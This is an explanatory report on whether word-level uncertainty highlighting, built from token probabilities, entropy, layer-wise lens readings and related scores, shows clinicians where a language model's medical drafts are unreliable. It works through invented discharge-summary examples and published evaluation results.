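# Word-level uncertainty highlighting for clinicians and whether it shows where a language model is unreliable

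## What does an uncertainty highlight show, and what might a clinician take it to mean?

An uncertainty highlight is shading on a word of text that gets darker as a language model's uncertainty score for that word rises. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Software built on such models now drafts discharge summaries, writes up clinic visits and answers medical questions, and a clinician usually has to check the result. The shading is meant to direct that check, so that a doctor with two minutes for a page can start with the dark words. This helps only if the dark words are the ones that need checking and the doctor understands what the shading means, and either condition can fail without the other.

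Here is an invented draft for a patient who is going home. It loosely follows a real case that *Reverse Probing* (Xiao, Soni and Wang, 2026) reproduces from a Boston hospital's records. Bold type represents shading.

> You came to the hospital because you were seeing double. A CT scan of your head showed nothing acute. We suspect that an **ischemic** event harmed a nerve to your eye muscles. Please use artificial tears **four** times a day in both eyes, and keep taking metoprolol at the dose you use at home.

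The doctor who signs this might draw several conclusions from which words are shaded, but none of them follows from the shading alone. The doctor might conclude from the shading on "four" that the number is probably wrong. A more cautious doctor might conclude only that the evidence for it is weak, and open the chart to look. With "ischemic" (caused by a loss of blood supply), the doctor might think the diagnosis itself is in doubt. Metoprolol, a heart drug, has no shading, so the doctor may assume it has already been checked.

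### Tokens, probabilities and layers

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of one. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) gives the example of "uncertainty" split into "un", "certain" and "ty". At each step the model takes in its instructions, the patient's record and everything written so far, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Suppose that after "use artificial tears" it assigns 0.40 to "four", 0.25 to "three", 0.20 to "as" (the start of "as needed") and 0.15 to all other tokens combined. The software picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

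If the software picks "four", the token probability is 0.40, and its natural logarithm, the log probability, is about −0.92. The next token, "times", might have a probability of 0.99 and a log probability of −0.01, because little else can follow. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the possible next tokens, so it is close to zero at "times" and much higher at "four". The simplest highlights use a darker colour where the token probability is low or the entropy is high.

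Each word's probability depends on the words before it. After "four", the words "times a day" are highly probable, so they get little highlighting even if the whole instruction is wrong.

A language model processes its input through a stack of layers to produce the next-token distribution. Each layer reworks a long list of numbers for every token position and passes it on. Qwen3-14B, one of the models tested in *SpanUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), has 40 layers, and the largest models that Xiao and colleagues used have 80. Normally only the last layer's numbers are turned into the next-token distribution, but researchers can also read the numbers from earlier layers. A layer map displays an uncertainty score for each layer.

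### Uncertainty, reliability and explanation

A clinician could take shading on "four" as a claim about the model's uncertainty, its reliability, or its reasons for writing the word. Uncertainty here means that the model divided its probability among several tokens at that point. Reliability means how often the model's statements of this kind are correct or supported by the patient's record. A token probability directly supports only the claim about uncertainty, and the other two need separate evidence.

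Xiao and colleagues explicitly distinguish uncertainty from reliability. They define measuring uncertainty as estimating how confident a model is in its own predictions, whether or not those predictions are true. Uncertainty and reliability can differ within a single sentence, as Zhang and colleagues illustrate with one that dates Marie Curie's Nobel Prize in Physics to 1901 instead of 1903. A word-by-word score marks "physicist" as moderately uncertain, although it is correct, because other words could easily have stood there. "Ischemic" may be dark in the draft for the same reason, since "vascular" would have done nearly as well.

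A word without a highlight may also be wrong. Villavicencio and colleagues note that current methods for scoring uncertainty are often overconfident when the answer is wrong. Their display also lets readers move the threshold below which words lose their highlighting, so a word can go from marked to unmarked without any change in the evidence for it.

Reliability is also ambiguous, because a statement can be correct and still lack support in the record. Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, had two senior medical students mark the unsupported spans in 100 summaries by doctors and 100 by language models. The students treated one section of the chart, the account of the hospital stay, as the only source of truth about the patient. If a doctor changed a drug an hour before discharge and that section did not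 mention it, the summary's mention of the change would count as unsupported. Xiao and colleagues calculate that unsupported spans make up 7.33% of the tokens in the doctors' summaries and 2.05% in the models'. Hegselmann and colleagues warn that such passages are common in doctors' summaries and usually not errors, so the difference does not mean that the doctors were wrong more than three times as often.

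Support also comes in degrees. Abridge's *The Science of Confabulation Elimination*, a white paper from a company that sells note-writing software, sorts claims into five grades: directly supported by the conversation, reasonably inferred from it, questionably inferred from it, not mentioned in it, and contradicted by it. If doctor and patient discuss metformin and the monitoring of HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar, and the note then refers to diabetes, Abridge treats that as a reasonable inference although nobody said the word. A clinician who takes shading to mean "weak evidence" is reading it as a grade on this scale, but a token probability does not measure how well the conversation supports a claim.

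Doubt about a diagnosis is also separate from a model's uncertainty about a word. Clinicians express this doubt in words such as "suspected" or "possible", and a faithful summary keeps them. *Possible or Definite?* (2026), a benchmark for whether language models preserve such wording, found a systematic drift towards certainty, which explicit instructions in the prompt did not fully prevent. A model might turn "possible pneumonia" into "pneumonia" with a token probability near 1. The word would then be pale, although the diagnosis was as doubtful as before. A word can also be dark when the diagnosis is beyond dispute, because the diagnosis may have several names that the model could have picked.

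As for explanation, Fan (2025), in *Integrating Explainability and Uncertainty Estimation in Medical AI*, a position paper, describes a gap between two kinds of tool. Explanation methods point to the inputs that influenced a prediction and give no indication of how far to trust it. Uncertainty methods give a degree of confidence and leave its cause open. In the draft, a score of 0.40 on "four" does not reveal whether the model drew the number from the chart, from habit or from a similar patient in its training data. The model that supplies the score need not even have written the text. Xiao and colleagues pass finished summaries through a model and read off, at every position, the probability of the word that already stands there. Half of those summaries came from doctors, and no map of a model's probabilities can explain why a doctor chose a word. (Whether such maps are faithful to a model's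 own workings, when the model is the author, is a harder question.)

It can also be unclear how much text the shading on a word applies to. Shading on "four" might cast doubt on the number, the whole instruction about the drops, or the link between the drops and this patient. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 lay readers to mark whatever seemed doubtful in long answers from a language model. The readers hesitated over how much to mark. Some of their doubts concerned single words, some whole paragraphs, and others the combination of two facts, such as a man's Italian ancestry and his childhood in San Francisco. Shading individual words offers no obvious way to show doubt about a combination. Mei and colleagues argue that a reader who notices a cue still has to work out what it refers to, why it matters and what to do about it.

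### Two kinds of uncertainty

Statisticians divide uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty is inherent in the data. If 30 of every 100 patients with identical records suffer a side effect, no model can predict from the records which 30 will. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. An estimate of 30% based on 3 patients out of 10 is much less reliable than one based on 3,000 out of 10,000, and more data would reduce this uncertainty.

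In medicine, Fan attributes aleatoric uncertainty to biological variation and to noise in scans and tests. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in knowledge, which for a model means limited training data or unfamiliar cases. Fan also lists distributional uncertainty, which arises when a patient belongs to a group that the training data barely covered.

A single token probability mixes these together, so the colour is the same whichever one is responsible. The model may have given "four" a probability of 0.40 because the chart never states how often to use the drops, in which case the doctor should ask the eye clinic. Or the model may have been trained on few notes from eye clinics, in which case the doctor should be more suspicious of every line about eyes, shaded or not. Or "four times a day" and "every six hours" may both be fine, and the doctor doesn't need to do anything.

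### How to grade a highlight

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the frequency of being right. If 100 statements each carry 90% confidence, 90 of them should be correct; if only 75 are, the scores are overconfident by 15 percentage points. Token probabilities can be well calibrated for how a text continues without being calibrated for whether it is clinically correct. For example, a probability of 0.40 on "four" may closely match how often notes like this one continue with "four", but that doesn't mean there is a 40% chance that four times a day is the right instruction for this patient.

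Discrimination is a score's ability to rank wrong items above right ones. A score of 0.02 for every wrong word and 0.01 for every right one discriminates perfectly, even though these numbers would be absurd as probabilities of error. For a highlight, discrimination arguably matters more than accurate probabilities, since readers see darker and lighter words and seldom see a number.

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen error has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen non-error, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If one wrong word scores 0.6 and four right words score 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the wrong word outranks three of the four and the AUROC is 0.75. In *Confidence Is Not Probability* (2026), a study of 2,000 clinical summaries by four models, token log probability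 predicted whether a summary was reliable with an AUROC of only 0.583.

When errors are rare, a highlight can have a good AUROC even though most of the text it marks is sound. Suppose 205 of 10,000 tokens in model-written summaries are unsupported (the 2.05% above). An on-or-off highlight that marks 164 of these (80%) and 980 of the 9,795 sound tokens (10%) has an AUROC of 0.85, which looks strong. But only 14% of the marked tokens are unsupported, so the doctor checks about six sound tokens for each unsupported one.

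The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) shows this. Precision is the share of marked items that are errors, and the AUPRC summarizes it across detection rates. Guessing scores about 0.02, the share of errors in the data, and the imaginary highlight scores about 0.12. Xiao and colleagues use AUPRC as their main measure for this reason.

### Where medicine uses or proposes such displays

For discharge summaries, word-level scoring is a research proposal. Xiao and colleagues call their method a practical candidate for real-time clinical use, but they tested it on stored records, and only on discharge summaries. For medical question answering, Villavicencio and colleagues built a working display and tested it in an experiment with 192 participants. The display shades each word of an answer in red, darker for a lower probability, and shows the exact value when the reader hovers over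 the word. Outside medicine, Microsoft's design guidance *Uncertainty highlighting* presents marking low-probability tokens as a way to set expectations about an AI system, and warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and need testing with a system's actual users.

The commercial products closest to word-level uncertainty highlighting are those that draft visit notes, but the resemblance can mislead. HealthScribe, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), transcribes a consultation and drafts a note from it. It returns a confidence score for every transcribed word (AWS, 2025). AWS's developer reference, *MedicalScribeTranscriptItem*, defines that score as a number from 0 to 1 that rises with the probability that the word matches what someone said. The score doesn't measure whether the note is medically correct. Abridge gives the example of a patient who names Prozac and then corrects it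 to Lexapro. A transcript could record "Prozac" correctly, with a score near 1, and a note that repeated it would still name the wrong drug.

AWS HealthScribe treats the drafted note differently, linking every sentence to the transcript passages behind it so that the clinician can compare the two. Abridge runs a separate model that looks for unsupported claims and a system that corrects them before the clinician sees the draft. It also offers links from the draft to the evidence. Both designs direct the clinician to the source conversation, where a mistaken "Prozac" would be apparent.

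## How does a word get its colour?

The display that Villavicencio and colleagues built for medical answers makes a good recipe, because it needs only the numbers that some models return along with their text. The answers came from gpt-4o-mini, an OpenAI model that supplies a log probability for each token. Five steps turn these into red words:

1. Drop the tokens that carry no meaning of their own, such as punctuation and formatting symbols.
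2. If a word consists of several tokens, average their log probabilities.
3. Convert the result into an uncertainty score, 1 − exp(log probability), which runs from 0 to 1.
4. Colour the background of the word red, darker for a higher score.
5. Emphasize only the words whose score exceeds a threshold, which the reader can move.

For a word that is a single token, the conversion undoes the logarithm and subtracts the probability from 1. In the invented discharge draft, "four" had a probability of 0.40, so its score is 0.60. "Times", at 0.99, scores 0.01. At a threshold of 0.5, "four" is red and "times" is plain, and at 0.7 both are plain. No step uses the patient's record or any medical source. Villavicencio and colleagues chose token probabilities because they are common and easy to obtain, and left open how their accuracy compares with that of other scores.

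Some of these steps lose information. Dropping punctuation makes sense for full stops, which often have a middling probability because the sentence could have gone on. In a dose, however, the decimal point may be the token where the model's probability splits between "2 mg" and "2.5 mg", and dropping all punctuation would hide that uncertainty. A designer could also give the darkest red to the most uncertain word in each answer, but then every answer would have a dark word, even one with high probabilities throughout.

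### Surprise, entropy and margin

The score in the recipe is a rescaled form of surprise, which is one of three common ways to score a position in the text:

- Surprise = −log p(x), where x is the token that the software wrote.
- Entropy = −Σ p(i) log p(i), summed over all the tokens i that could have come next.
- Top-two margin = the probability of the likeliest token minus that of the runner-up.

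When the model is uncertain, surprise and entropy are high and the margin is low. Only surprise depends on which token the software picked; entropy and the margin describe the whole distribution.

Suppose a model wrote "an ischemic event harmed a nerve" after giving "harmed" a probability of 0.60 and each of forty other verbs, such as "damaged" and "injured", a probability of 0.01. The surprise is 0.51, which the recipe converts to a score of 0.40. The margin is 0.59, so "harmed" looks much more likely than any alternative. But the entropy is 2.15, about as high as for an even choice among eight or nine words, so a highlight based on entropy could be dark. If the software had randomly drawn one of the other forty verbs instead, the surprise would be 4.61 and the score 0.99, but the entropy and margin would be the same.

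Suppose that for a dose elsewhere in the draft, the model gave "50" a probability of 0.60 and "25" a probability of 0.40. The surprise at "50" is again 0.51. The entropy is only 0.67, because there are just two candidates, and the margin is 0.20. Surprise ranks the verb and the dose equally, and entropy ranks the verb as more uncertain. Only the margin ranks the dose as more uncertain, and the dose is presumably the word a doctor would want marked.

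The entropy also depends on how much of the distribution the software can access. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) keeps a fixed number of the most likely candidates, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and computes the entropy from those. With five candidates, the entropy at "harmed" would fall from 2.15 to 0.32, because the sum would leave out thirty-six of the forty alternatives. The terminology can also be confusing, because *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (Duan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) uses "token entropy" for −log p(x), which this report calls surprise.

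### Putting a word back together

The averaging step matters a great deal for medical vocabulary. "Anticholinergic" describes drugs that block the chemical messenger acetylcholine, and a language model may write it as four tokens: "Ant", "ich", "olin" and "ergic". Suppose their probabilities are 0.20, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.99. Nearly all the uncertainty is in the first token, where the model could have begun a different word. After "Ant" and "ich", the remaining tokens mostly just complete the spelling.

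| How to merge the pieces | Uncertainty of "Anticholinergic" | Red at a threshold of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
| Average the log probabilities | 0.34 | No |
| Average the probabilities | 0.21 | No |
| Multiply the probabilities | 0.81 | Yes |
| Take the least likely piece | 0.80 | Yes |
| Take the most likely piece | 0.01 | No |

The model's output is identical in every row, so the merging rule alone decides whether the doctor sees a red word. Multiplying has the clearest meaning, since the product, 0.19, is the probability the model gave to the whole word as spelled by these tokens. Averaging measures how predictable a typical token was, and it hides more doubt the more tokens a word has. If the first token has a probability of 0.20 and the later ones are certain, averaging the logs gives an uncertainty of 0.80 for a word of one token, 0.55 for two, 0.33 for four and 0.24 for six. Long drug and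 disease names therefore get a fainter highlight, although they are among the words a doctor most needs to check.

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case in which a model gave the wrong diagnosis, "Anticholinergic Toxicity". The phrase was five tokens long, the four above plus "toxicity". The model was highly uncertain about "Ant" but gave the later tokens high probabilities. Averaging the five probabilities produced a confidence of 0.754, so a display using that average would give the wrong diagnosis an uncertainty of about 0.25 and shade it only lightly.

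Rules with similar names can compute different things. Ren and colleagues use "maximum sequence probability" for the probability of the most likely token in the answer, as in the last row of the table. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) uses "maximum probability" for a score that multiplies all the probabilities together. For "Anticholinergic", the first rule would give an uncertainty of 0.01 and the second 0.81.

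Some evidence favours multiplying, though it comes from merging the words of a whole claim, not the pieces of one word. Dentan and colleagues compared the mean, maximum, geometric mean and product across 16 models and four European languages, and the product worked best for every scoring method they tried. Fadeeva and colleagues also found it slightly better than the alternatives for their own score. The drawback is that multiplying tends to make longer claims look more uncertain. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.95 each multiply to 0.60, so the claim gets an uncertainty of 0.40 even though none of its words is doubtful.

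For whole answers, neither total surprise nor surprise averaged over length is consistently better. Wu, Yu and Zhou (2024) compared the two in *Uncertainty Estimation of Large Language Models in Medical Question Answering*, using older Llama 2 models. With the larger model, the total discriminated better on questions about research abstracts (an AUROC of 0.57 against 0.45) but worse on medical exam questions (0.40 against 0.51). A designer therefore can't assume that one rule suits every kind of text.

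### Giving more weight to the words that matter

The rules so far treat every token alike. Duan and colleagues argue that this lets unimportant words dominate the total surprise. In their example, a model asked for the ratio of an object's mass to its volume answers "density of an object". "Density" is the answer, but "of" contributes an extremely large share of the surprise.

Their correction measures how much each token matters by deleting it. A separate model scores the similarity of the text with and without the token from 0 to 1, and the token's relevance is 1 minus that similarity. Dividing each relevance by the total gives weights that add up to 1:

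weighted surprise of a token = −log p(token) × relevance of the token ÷ total relevance

Suppose the surprises of "density", "of", "an" and "object" are 0.1, 2.0, 0.3 and 0.2, and their relevances are 0.60, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.10. A plain average of the surprises is 0.65, most of it due to "of". Dividing each relevance by their total, 0.80, gives weights of 0.75, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.13, and the weighted surprises add up to 0.24. In a display, "of" would lose nearly all its colour.

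Duan and colleagues found that in one model's answers to questions about a passage, most tokens had low relevance, and together these tokens supplied most of the surprise. Weighting surprise by relevance helped little on its own. Across four chat models and two sets of general and science questions, the average AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.675 with the plain sum of surprises and 0.678 with the weighted sum. A different step, comparing several sampled answers to the same question, raised it to 0.727. The weighted sum did improve on averaging surprise over length, which scored 0.644. These tests scored whole answers, so they do not show how well the weights would pick out individual wrong words.

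Relevance weights also don't correct for synonyms. "Ischemic" matters a lot to the meaning of the draft's sentence about the nerve, so the weights would make it darker even if the model's only alternative was "vascular".

### Counting only the alternatives that conflict

Fadeeva and colleagues address that problem with claim-conditioned probability. They distinguish three reasons why a model's probability may be spread out at a given word. In a biography, the model might be able to continue with either the year a person graduated or the subject they studied. It might have two wordings for the same fact, such as "art" and "painting". Or it might have several incompatible facts, with "painting", "acting" and "sculpture" all likely as the subject. Only conflict between facts bears on whether the sentence is true, so the score tries to remove the rest:

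claim-conditioned probability = P(same meaning) ÷ [P(same meaning) + P(contradicting meaning)]

To compute the fraction for a word, the software replaces the word in the text with each of about ten of the likeliest words at that position. A second model, an entailment classifier, then labels each new version as implying the original, contradicting it, or neither. Replacements that imply the original count in both the top and the bottom of the fraction, those that contradict it count only in the bottom, and neutral ones count in neither. The score of a claim is 1 minus the product of its words' fractions.

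Suppose "ischemic" had a probability of 0.45, "vascular" 0.40 and "inflammatory" 0.05, with the remaining 0.10 on words that would have begun some other statement. The plain uncertainty of "ischemic" is 0.55. If the classifier accepts "vascular" as equivalent and labels "inflammatory" a contradiction, the claim-conditioned probability is 0.85 ÷ 0.90, or 0.94. The uncertainty falls to 0.06, and "ischemic" loses its red highlight, which it had only because a synonym took some of the probability.

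The frequency of the eye drops is a harder case. "Four" had a probability of 0.40, "three" 0.25 and "as" (for "as needed") 0.20. Suppose the numeral "4" had 0.10 and neutral words had the remaining 0.05. If the classifier also labels "as" neutral, because it begins a different sort of phrase, the uncertainty is 1 − 0.50 ÷ 0.75, or 0.33. But "as needed" and "four times a day" are conflicting instructions, and if the classifier labels them contradictory, the uncertainty is 0.47. With a threshold of 0.4, the word is red only in the second case. Fadeeva and colleagues call for more careful study of how such classifiers perform across subjects and kinds of text.

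The way claim-conditioned probability treats function words could also cause trouble in a clinic. The method assigns a value of 1 to every word on a standard list, which raised the AUROC by 0.03 on biographies. The list, from the programming toolkit NLTK, includes "no" and "not", so doubt about the "no" in "no bleeding" would add nothing to the score.

The resulting display highlights claims instead of single words. It compares each claim's score with a threshold that the researchers set on separate data, and it doesn't highlight words that belong to both a reliable and an unreliable claim. In a biography of the singer Madonna, this method highlighted a wrong number of awards, whereas the plain product of probabilities highlighted a true claim. On 100 hand-checked claims from Vicuna 13b, an older open model, claim-conditioned probability had an AUROC of 0.78, against 0.69 for the best plain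 score. With GPT-3.5-turbo and automatic checking, the figures were only 0.58 and 0.54. Fadeeva and colleagues suggest that the gain may have been small because OpenAI's interface returned at most five alternatives per token.

Dentan and colleagues kept the idea of contradiction but replaced the classifier with counts of which tokens appear next to each other on Wikipedia. In their main example, a model writes a price beginning "$1," and both "699" and "499" are likely. These tokens tend to have the same neighbours, so one could replace the other in a text, and the method treats a large overlap as a sign of contradiction. A little later, the model could write "an" or "the", which have different neighbours, so the method treats them as compatible. The score is high only when the probability is spread over several candidates that contradict each other.

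Dentan and colleagues tested the score on 9,359 claims from hand-checked answers. When each method flagged claims from most to least uncertain until it had found a fifth of the false ones, average precision was 78% for the new score and 69% for claim-conditioned probability. Claim-conditioned probability had the higher AUROC over all claims, but at comparable accuracy it added 46% to the model's running time, against 5.6% for the new score. Most of the new score's signal comes from the token probabilities. In one comparison, token probabilities alone gave an AUPRC of 0.452, contradictions alone gave 0.404, and the two together gave 0.476. The researchers studied only false statements about the world and excluded conflicts with a source text, which are the main concern in a discharge summary.

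### Which models return token probabilities

These scores require different numbers of token probabilities. Surprise requires only the probability of the token the model wrote. The margin requires the two highest probabilities, claim-conditioned probability requires about the ten highest, and exact entropy requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary. Outside developers can no longer get even the written token's probability from several of the leading commercial models.

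Developers can run Anthropic's Claude models through software written for OpenAI's, but requests for log probabilities made this way are "ignored" and the corresponding field in the response is "always empty" (Anthropic, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*). In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced that Gemini models on Google's cloud service would return the probability of each chosen token and its top alternatives. A developer later asked on Google's forum why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not, and was told that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return log probabilities (J_Kvt, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*).

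Whether OpenAI's models return log probabilities has depended on whether reasoning is switched on. A reasoning model writes out its working, usually hidden from the user, before it answers. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users got log probabilities from models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off. One user quotes the error message that developers would otherwise expect: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". Microsoft's 2025 documentation for the OpenAI models it hosts gave the same restriction. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 can still run without reasoning. But its reference page for a newer model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists reasoning settings from "low" to "max" and no setting that turns reasoning off. EvoLink, a vendor, says that GPT-6 Astra rejects requests for log probabilities.

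Access can also be partial. One user in the forum thread found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the probability of the chosen token but failed when asked for two or more alternatives, though another user later got twenty alternatives from GPT-5.4. With only the chosen token's probability, a developer can compute surprise but not the margin, entropy or claim-conditioned probability. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reported that the log probabilities came back empty whenever the answer had to follow a fixed format. That could rule out highlighting based on these probabilities in medical software that fills in a form with set fields.

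Reasoning would be a problem for the highlighting even if the probabilities were available. A model may choose "four" over "three" in its reasoning and then copy "four" into the answer with a probability near 1. The word would be pale because the display does not cover the reasoning, where the uncertainty arose.

If a company doesn't release its model's token probabilities, only the company can draw this kind of map of the model's output. A hospital could also draw one by running an open-weight model, whose internal numbers anyone can download, on its own computers. Ren and colleagues, for example, tested token-level scores only on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, and used other methods for GPT-4.1.

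A hospital could also fall back on Xiao and colleagues' approach, in which an open model scores the closed model's finished text. Fadeeva and colleagues object to using a second model this way because it might have written something different, which biases any test of the scores. The word "four" in the line about the drops might be highlighted red because the open model gives "three" a higher probability, even if the model that wrote the draft gave "four" a probability of 0.99.

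## What do layer-by-layer uncertainty maps measure?

The scores discussed so far all come from the probabilities at a model's last layer. With an open-weight model, a hospital could also examine the earlier layers and map uncertainty on a grid, with a column for each word and a row for each layer. A model that gives a wrong dose a probability of 0.99 at the last layer might have given it a lower probability at a middle layer, and the map could in principle show this.

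The meaning of a dark cell depends on how the software fills the grid. If the software converts each layer's numbers into a provisional next-token distribution and computes its entropy, a dark cell means many words were still candidates. If it runs the model many times with random parts switched off, a dark cell means the numbers representing a word changed a lot from run to run.

### Reading a prediction out of every layer

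Each layer of a language model adds to the numbers it receives instead of replacing them. Part of what it adds comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, such as the chart's line about eye drops. The rest comes from a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time and supplies much of what the model learned in training. Researchers call the running total the residual stream:

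x(ℓ) = x(ℓ − 1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the total after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is what attention added and m(ℓ) is what the feed-forward network added.

After the last layer, the model rescales the total and multiplies it by a matrix W, which produces one number for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020, applies the same steps to an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there. Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *TriLens*, then take the entropy of lens(z), the resulting distribution:

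lens(z) = softmax(W × rescaled z), where z is the set of numbers to read

Suppose a draft says "take 50 mg" and the model has 40 layers. At the position of "take", the lens might return these distributions:

| Layer | Provisional next token | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 tokens, all equally likely | 6.91 |
| 20 | "50", "25", "75" and "100", at 0.25 each | 1.39 |
| 40 | "50" at 0.60, "25" at 0.40 | 0.67 |

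The column for "50" would fade from dark to pale. The software has to read the layers at "take" and put the colour on "50", because the model uses the numbers at each position to predict the next word. If the software coloured the word at the position it read, every colour would be one word too early.

The dark cell at layer 10 doesn't necessarily mean that the model was uncertain about the dose. Training fits W to the last layer, and an earlier layer may hold the same information in a form that W decodes poorly. The tuned lens, which Nora Belrose and colleagues proposed in 2023, is meant to correct for this. For each layer, it learns how to scale and shift the numbers to bring the provisional distribution closer to the final one. This changes the entropies, so maps made with and without the adjustment can show different colours for the same computation.

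The choice of lens seems to matter less for detecting errors. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict from layer readings whether a model's answer was correct. On three Llama models and two sets of questions, the tuned lens gave a lower AUROC than the logit lens in all six comparisons, but never by more than 0.03.

Entropy also doesn't depend on which token is most probable. Suppose layer 20 gave "25" a probability of 0.99 and "50" a probability of 0.01, and the last layer reversed these probabilities. The entropy would be 0.06 at both layers, so both cells would be pale even though the model had switched from one dose to another.

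A different score, which compares each layer's distribution with the final layer's, would be high at layer 20. Yang and colleagues adapted it from DoLa, a method that contrasts layers to make a model's output more factual. A classifier that used this score to detect wrong answers had an AUROC of between 0.76 and 0.89 on four sets of questions. But adding the score to a classifier that already used Yang and colleagues' own entropies raised the average AUROC by less than 0.001.

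### Detecting wrong answers from the layers

Yang and colleagues apply the lens to the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream at each layer, so a model with 28 layers yields 84 entropies. They warn that the lens on a single component shows only which tokens that component promotes, and is not itself a next-token prediction.

They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of general-knowledge and reading questions, usually with 10,000 examples each. Half the answers were wrong. A small neural network learned from 80% of the examples to tell wrong answers from right ones, and the researchers tested it on the rest. Averaged over the twelve combinations of model and question set, the published results come to the following:

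| Information used | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Entropy of the final output, adjusted for length | 0.68 |
| Residual-stream entropy at the single best layer | 0.76 |
| Residual-stream entropy at every layer | 0.87 |
| All three entropies at every layer | 0.91 |

Some of the gain comes from training, since the network in the bottom rows learned from thousands of labelled answers while the output entropy in the top row is a fixed formula. Training doesn't explain all of the gain, because an earlier detector that also learned from labelled answers, but used a measure of how each layer updates the residual stream, averaged 0.79.

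The best single layer varied widely between question sets. For Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, it was one of the first three on two sets and the second-to-last on the other two. A designer therefore couldn't show just one row of the grid and expect it to work for every kind of question. The neural network can give each layer a different weight, but a doctor looking at the grid sees only the raw entropies. The network also did worse on question sets it wasn't trained on. Its average AUROC was 0.91 when Yang and colleagues trained and tested it on questions from the same set, and 0.85 when they tested it on a different set.

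The separate components give a doctor little evidence of where an error came from. For example, a dark feed-forward cell does not establish that the model was relying on its memory instead of the chart. According to Yang and colleagues, attention and the feed-forward network usually support the same token in a correct answer and may support different ones in a wrong answer. But a direct measure of disagreement between the two improved the AUROC by only 0.001 on average once the classifier had the three entropies. The more useful component also varied by model. It was attention in Gemma-2 and generally the feed-forward network in Llama-3.

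Liu and colleagues found a similar benefit from inner layers with a simpler classifier, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They tested six models on trivia questions and multiple-choice exams. The classifier used the entropy at each layer, the surprise and rank of the token the model wrote, and whether that token was among the most probable. With the logit lens, the AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.85 on trivia and between 0.71 and 0.94 on the exams. When they instead asked the models to rate their confidence in their trivia answers from 0 to 100, the AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.78.

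The classifier's accuracy is less impressive than its AUROC in some cases. Gemma 2 answered most of the trivia questions correctly, so always predicting "correct" would have been 73.5% accurate. The logit-lens classifier was 77.4% accurate.

In Liu and colleagues' tests, all the inner layers together predicted correctness better than the last layer alone. Yet when the classifier was given every layer, it relied most on the last layer's entropy and surprise. The inner layers seem to add many small signals, each weaker than the final output. Another layer signal, which measures how much the feed-forward network changes the provisional distribution, worked on trivia, with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.77, but not on the multiple-choice exams, where its AUROC was 0.54 to 0.56.

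None of these tests shows whether a layer map can locate a wrong word. Both teams labelled whole answers as right or wrong, whereas Xiao and colleagues, whose Reverse Probing also uses layer signals, had labels for individual words. Answers in Yang and colleagues' tests had at most 32 tokens. A discharge summary is much longer and usually mostly accurate, so a detector could correctly flag the summary as containing an error without showing the doctor where it is.

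### When right and wrong answers look alike

*On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) found little sign of a pattern that would make wrong words easy to recognize in the grid, such as a probability that rises late or wavers. It used the tuned lens to follow the probability of the model's final choice from layer to layer in 5 models on 12 datasets, and treated wrong predictions as the ones with more epistemic uncertainty. Right and wrong predictions had largely similar curves, with a sudden rise in confidence at about the same layers. The paper concludes that this casts doubt on simple methods for detecting uncertainty while a model is running.

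The detectors' results are compatible with this finding because the detectors use more information than a single token's probability. A curve of the chosen token's probability would not distinguish the earlier examples "harmed" and "50", although their entropies were very different.

A classifier can also combine differences that are too small to see in any one layer. For Qwen2.5-7B on one question set, Yang and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.63 from the best single layer of the residual stream and 0.91 from all three entropies at all layers. This supports attaching a warning to a whole answer more than giving doctors a picture to interpret, since they can't weigh 84 shades for every word.

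The test design may also have made wrong answers easier to detect. Yang and colleagues ran each model over prepared text, and for two of the four question sets the labels came with the data, so some of the wrong answers were probably ones the model would never have written. The study of probability curves followed tokens that the model had chosen, which necessarily end up with a fairly high probability. A clinician checking a model's own draft is also looking at tokens the model chose.

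*On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* also reports evidence that more capable models may process uncertainty differently. The detectors' results come from models with 3 to 13 billion parameters released by 2024, so they may not hold for the much stronger models of 2026.

### Switching units off at random

Dropout is a training technique that turns off a random share of a network's units at each step, so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally disable it after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on. The software runs the same text through the model repeatedly, with different units off each time, and measures how much the results vary. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani showed in 2016 that this approximates Bayesian inference, in which many plausible versions of a model each make a prediction. If the predictions differ,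 the training data were not enough to determine the answer, so the variation serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

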